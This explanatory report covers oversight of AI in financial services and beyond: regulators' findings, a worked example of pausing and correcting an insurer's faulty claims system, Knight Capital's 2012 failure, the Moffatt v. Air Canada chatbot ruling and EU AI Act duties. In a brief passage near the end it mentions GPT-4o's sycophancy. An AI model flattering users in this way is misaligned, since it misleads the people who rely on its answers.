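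APRA also found that institutions relied on checks of samples at a single point in time, although models can change or degrade afterward. Few had continuous validation or monitoring that would promptly reveal drift, bias or a failed control. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to examine AI, particularly agents and automated decisions. Many institutions relied on written policy or checks after the fact, instead of technical restrictions, to control staff use of AI tools.

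These weaknesses reinforce one another. A board that can't question a supplier needs internal auditors who can, but auditors without the right skills will also rely on the supplier's documents. The board can then receive the same claims twice, once from the supplier and once as internal assurance.

The regulator expects institutions to assign an owner for every stage of a system's life, including its retirement, and to have credible fallback processes wherever AI supports critical operations. It also expects boards to oversee "clearly defined triggers" for acting when a system doesn't work as intended. The letter doesn't report how many institutions had each weakness, and the sample was made up of large firms. Smaller firms may have fewer AI systems but also fewer specialists.

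The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) followed with its own examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026), published on October 19. It drew them from its supervision, its contacts with industry and its AI testing programs. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists three areas: the treatment of consumers, including vulnerable ones; governance and accountability; and operational resilience. Firms had welcomed the FCA's decision not to write special rules for AI, but found it hard to tell how the existing rules applied to new situations.

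The areas for improvement resemble APRA's findings. O'Hanlon (2026) reports the FCA's concern about dependence on suppliers in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. A press release that Wraight (2026) republished in *Data Quality for AI Governance* summarizes the findings as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. According to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, the FCA found failings at more than 200 firms, and lawyers expect it to respond with closer supervision and enforcement.

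In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle criticizes the examples of good practice for revealing little about what the regulator expects. They can show a firm what others have done, but not how much would be enough to protect a manager after something goes wrong.

In the UK, the Senior Managers Regime makes individuals answerable for defined parts of a financial firm. If a firm breaks a rule, the FCA can act against the responsible manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists this regime among the existing rules that apply to AI. If an insurer doesn't settle which manager answers for its claims system, the heads of claims, technology and risk could each believe another is accountable.

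The Mills Review, an FCA study of AI in consumer finance, left the regime unchanged, though A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects the regulator to clarify how it applies to autonomous AI. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the regulator's reminder that firms and their senior managers remain responsible when they use agents.

### From an alert to a corrected decision

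Suppose an assessor at the insurer listens to several recorded calls and realizes that the form has been producing made-up dates. Nobody yet knows how many refusals are affected.

| Step | What the insurer does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the alert | A duty manager looks at the evidence within an hour | The alert waits in a shared mailbox |
| Pause | Holds all refusal letters while payments continue | Nobody on duty has the authority |
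| Repair or roll back | Adds "unknown" to the form and sends affected claims to people | The earlier version has the same fault |
| Correct past decisions | Reopens the refusals that relied on the default date | Staff fix only future claims |
| Notify | Writes to affected customers and tells the software supplier | The letter waits for a complete investigation |

The insurer should not wait for proof before it pauses. It sends about 500 refusals each working day. If holding them for a day costs $2 each in extra work, the pause costs $1,000. If the fault is real and 30 of those refusals are wrong, sending them would deprive customers of $90,000. Let q be the probability that the fault is real. Pausing is worthwhile if

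q × $90,000 > $1,000

which is true if q is above about 1.1 percent. But a manager who counts only the insurer's own money will see wrongful refusals as savings, and then no value of q justifies a pause.

People under pressure may not make this calculation calmly, which is a reason to agree on triggers beforehand. For example, the insurer could hold its refusals whenever 72 or more of the 290 audited in a month turn out to be wrong. If 20 percent of refusals are usually wrong, chance alone would set off this trigger in about one month out of 40. If the share rose to 30 percent, it would go off almost every month.

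A manager with the authority to stop a system also needs another way to get the work done. Deciding 100,000 claims by hand, at half an hour each, would take about 357 full-time assessors. The insurer has five reviewers, so its manager can't realistically switch off the whole system for long, but holding only the refusals is feasible for several days. The law firm Freshfields describes a draft report in which financial institutions have "kill switches" for immediate intervention and ways for people to contest AI decisions. A kill switch is much easier to use if it can stop one kind of action without stopping the rest.

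Rolling back to an earlier version of the model won't help the insurer, because earlier versions learned from the same false dates. The repair also won't help customers the system has already refused. If lineage records show that 3,000 refusals relied on the default date, reopening them will take about 1,500 hours, or a month's work for 11 assessors. The data team then has to remove those refusals from the training data, or the next model will learn from them.

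The insurer would do better to write to all 3,000 customers immediately than to finish its investigation and write only to those with valid claims, because each customer can say whether they ever gave a date, which the assessors don't know. Some customers will get their hopes up for nothing, but a family waiting for repairs needs to know quickly, even if the insurer can't yet tell them everything.

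Practice makes these steps more reliable. In work on cyberattacks, the FCA found that exercises with sustained involvement from senior managers improved decisions during real incidents (Financial Institutions News, *FCA publishes good practice examples from Cyber Coordination Group*). The insurer could run a similar exercise by planting a false date and timing how long it takes someone to hold the letters.

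### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stock trading firm, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because of a software fault. No AI was involved, but a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission describes the events in unusual detail and shows how an organization can miss warnings and then intervene in the wrong way.

Knight used eight servers to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of the servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. The new code reused a flag, a marker in the order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003 but had never deleted it, so it was still on the eighth server.

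Power Peg was supposed to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the code that counted how much had been filled and did not retest Power Peg afterward. So when the eighth server received orders with the reused flag, it kept buying and selling without limit.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails to a group of staff, naming the order software and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

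In about 45 minutes, the software turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had no controls that would automatically stop orders when its losses or positions grew too large, and no adequate procedures for responding to such an incident. While searching for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers then ran Power Peg too, which made the problem worse. The firm later paid a $12 million penalty to settle the SEC's case.

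Knight had none of the incentives that favor wrongful refusals. The firm itself bore the loss, which averaged more than $10 million a minute, and everyone there wanted the trading to stop. It still failed because the people who received the warnings didn't treat them as such, and because nobody had prepared a safe way to stop. Making an organization pay for its own mistakes gives it a reason to prepare but doesn't ensure that it will.

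The mistaken removal also shows why rollback and stopping should be separate actions. A rollback works only if the newest change is at fault and the previous state was safe. Disconnecting all eight servers from the exchanges would have ended the trading whatever the cause.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

An airline's chatbot led to a much smaller loss, but the customer bore it first. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already traveled. It linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after the trip. Moffatt bought tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused.

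In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund. Of the steps above, it planned to repair the system but not to correct the decision the system had already affected.

In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It said a customer had no reason to know that one part of the website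 was more reliable than another. It awarded the customer, Moffatt, C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned only a false statement. Its reasoning still makes it harder for a company that deploys AI to blame the software. The company may have a claim against its supplier, but the customer doesn't have to work out which of them caused the mistake.

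Legal responsibility alone may be a weak incentive when each loss is small. If one misled customer in a hundred went to a tribunal and won C$650.88, the airline would pay about C$6.50 on average for each customer it misled. That could be less than the cost of checking the chatbot's answers. A regulator that looks at errors across many customers, or a company that searches its own logs for others affected, can address the harm to the 99 who never complain.

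### Are such failures inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have serious accidents however well people run them. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that people have no time to intervene. If a system is both, small faults will eventually combine into an accident, and added safety devices can increase the risk by creating more interactions. These accidents may be rare, but Perrow called them "normal" because they follow from how the system works.

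Researchers who studied high-reliability organizations questioned this conclusion. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) described how US aircraft carriers launch and land planes on a crowded deck with few serious accidents, despite inexperienced crews and constant turnover. They attributed this partly to frequent training, overlapping checks and a willingness to let authority move to whoever has the relevant knowledge. Even the lowest-ranking person on deck can suspend flight operations if they see a danger, without first asking a superior, whereas the insurer's clerk can't stop the system without approval.

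Critics of the AI industry also object that calling failures unavoidable excuses organizations that neglected ordinary checks. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue that many deployed AI systems don't work, and describe failures caused by impossible tasks, poor engineering and false claims about performance.

Knight Capital partly fits Perrow's theory. The reused flag, the forgotten function and the missed server were harmless separately, their combination was hard to foresee, and the first attempt at a repair made things worse. The system also ran too fast for people to think through their response. But Knight had 90 minutes of slack before the market opened, and assigning a second technician, deleting the forgotten function or setting an automatic limit on losses could have prevented most of the damage. The limit would have worked even if nobody had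 foreseen this combination.

Knight's staff could have treated the 97 unexplained emails as a possible sign of danger, a practice described in high-reliability research. Hindsight makes this look easier than it was. The emails looked unimportant partly because staff were used to ignoring such messages, and investigating every odd message could bring back the problem of false alerts.

Neglect explains Moffatt's case much better than Perrow's theory does. A chatbot that contradicts the page it links to is a simple fault, and the airline had months to correct its decision. The three overlapping faults in Claude in 2025 fit Perrow's theory better because they produced different symptoms on different platforms and hid one another. The GPT-4o case falls between these two, because OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy but hadn't anticipated how several individually helpful changes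 would combine.

Each position also has a weakness as a general theory. Perrow's is hard to refute, because a long record without accidents may mean that the accident hasn't happened yet. The high-reliability researchers chose organizations with good records. An aircraft carrier's crew also trains together under a command that can see a crash immediately, whereas an insurer can refuse valid claims for years without noticing. The charge of neglect is easiest to make after the event, when everyone knows which warning mattered.

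*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a literature review on managing the risks of general-purpose AI, found that some problems persist because the science is unsettled and others because organizations don't apply what is already agreed. Efforts to anticipate misuse suffer from both. The review found that methods remain immature and that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Companies could start making these lists now, even though the methods need better science. The review also identified AI safety practices that conflict with established risk management.

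### Current legal and voluntary duties

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for high-risk systems between providers and deployers. The high-risk category covers listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, as well as AI in certain regulated products.

| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Collects and analyzes data on performance throughout the system's life | Watches the system in use, following the provider's instructions |
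| Human oversight | Designs the system so that a person can interrupt it | Assigns people with the necessary competence, training and authority |
| Stopping | Corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls a system that breaks the rules | Suspends use if the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Serious incidents | Reports to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident | Immediately informs the provider, then the authorities |
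| Logs | Keeps those it controls for at least six months | Keeps those it controls for at least six months |

The reporting deadline is ten days after a death and two days for incidents such as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These rules did not apply to OpenAI, which reported the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for the listed uses from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. Separate duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and require developers of the models that pose the greatest risks to track and report serious incidents.

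The Act's high-risk duties may not cover the invented insurer even after 2027. The Act's high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not handling household claims. The insurer would still have to follow insurance, consumer and data protection law. APRA and the FCA also apply existing rules to AI, so firms still have responsibilities where no special AI duty applies.

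Leading AI companies signed an accord of voluntary commitments with the White House on September 29, 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

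A company can meet the December deadline by appointing a team that has no power to delay a release. The workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed already had ethics in their job descriptions but still struggled against launch schedules. The auditors' influence will depend partly on whether they can see internal incident records and report to someone other than the managers responsible for the launch. The auditors may also start work a month before the companies have minimum standards to be audited against.
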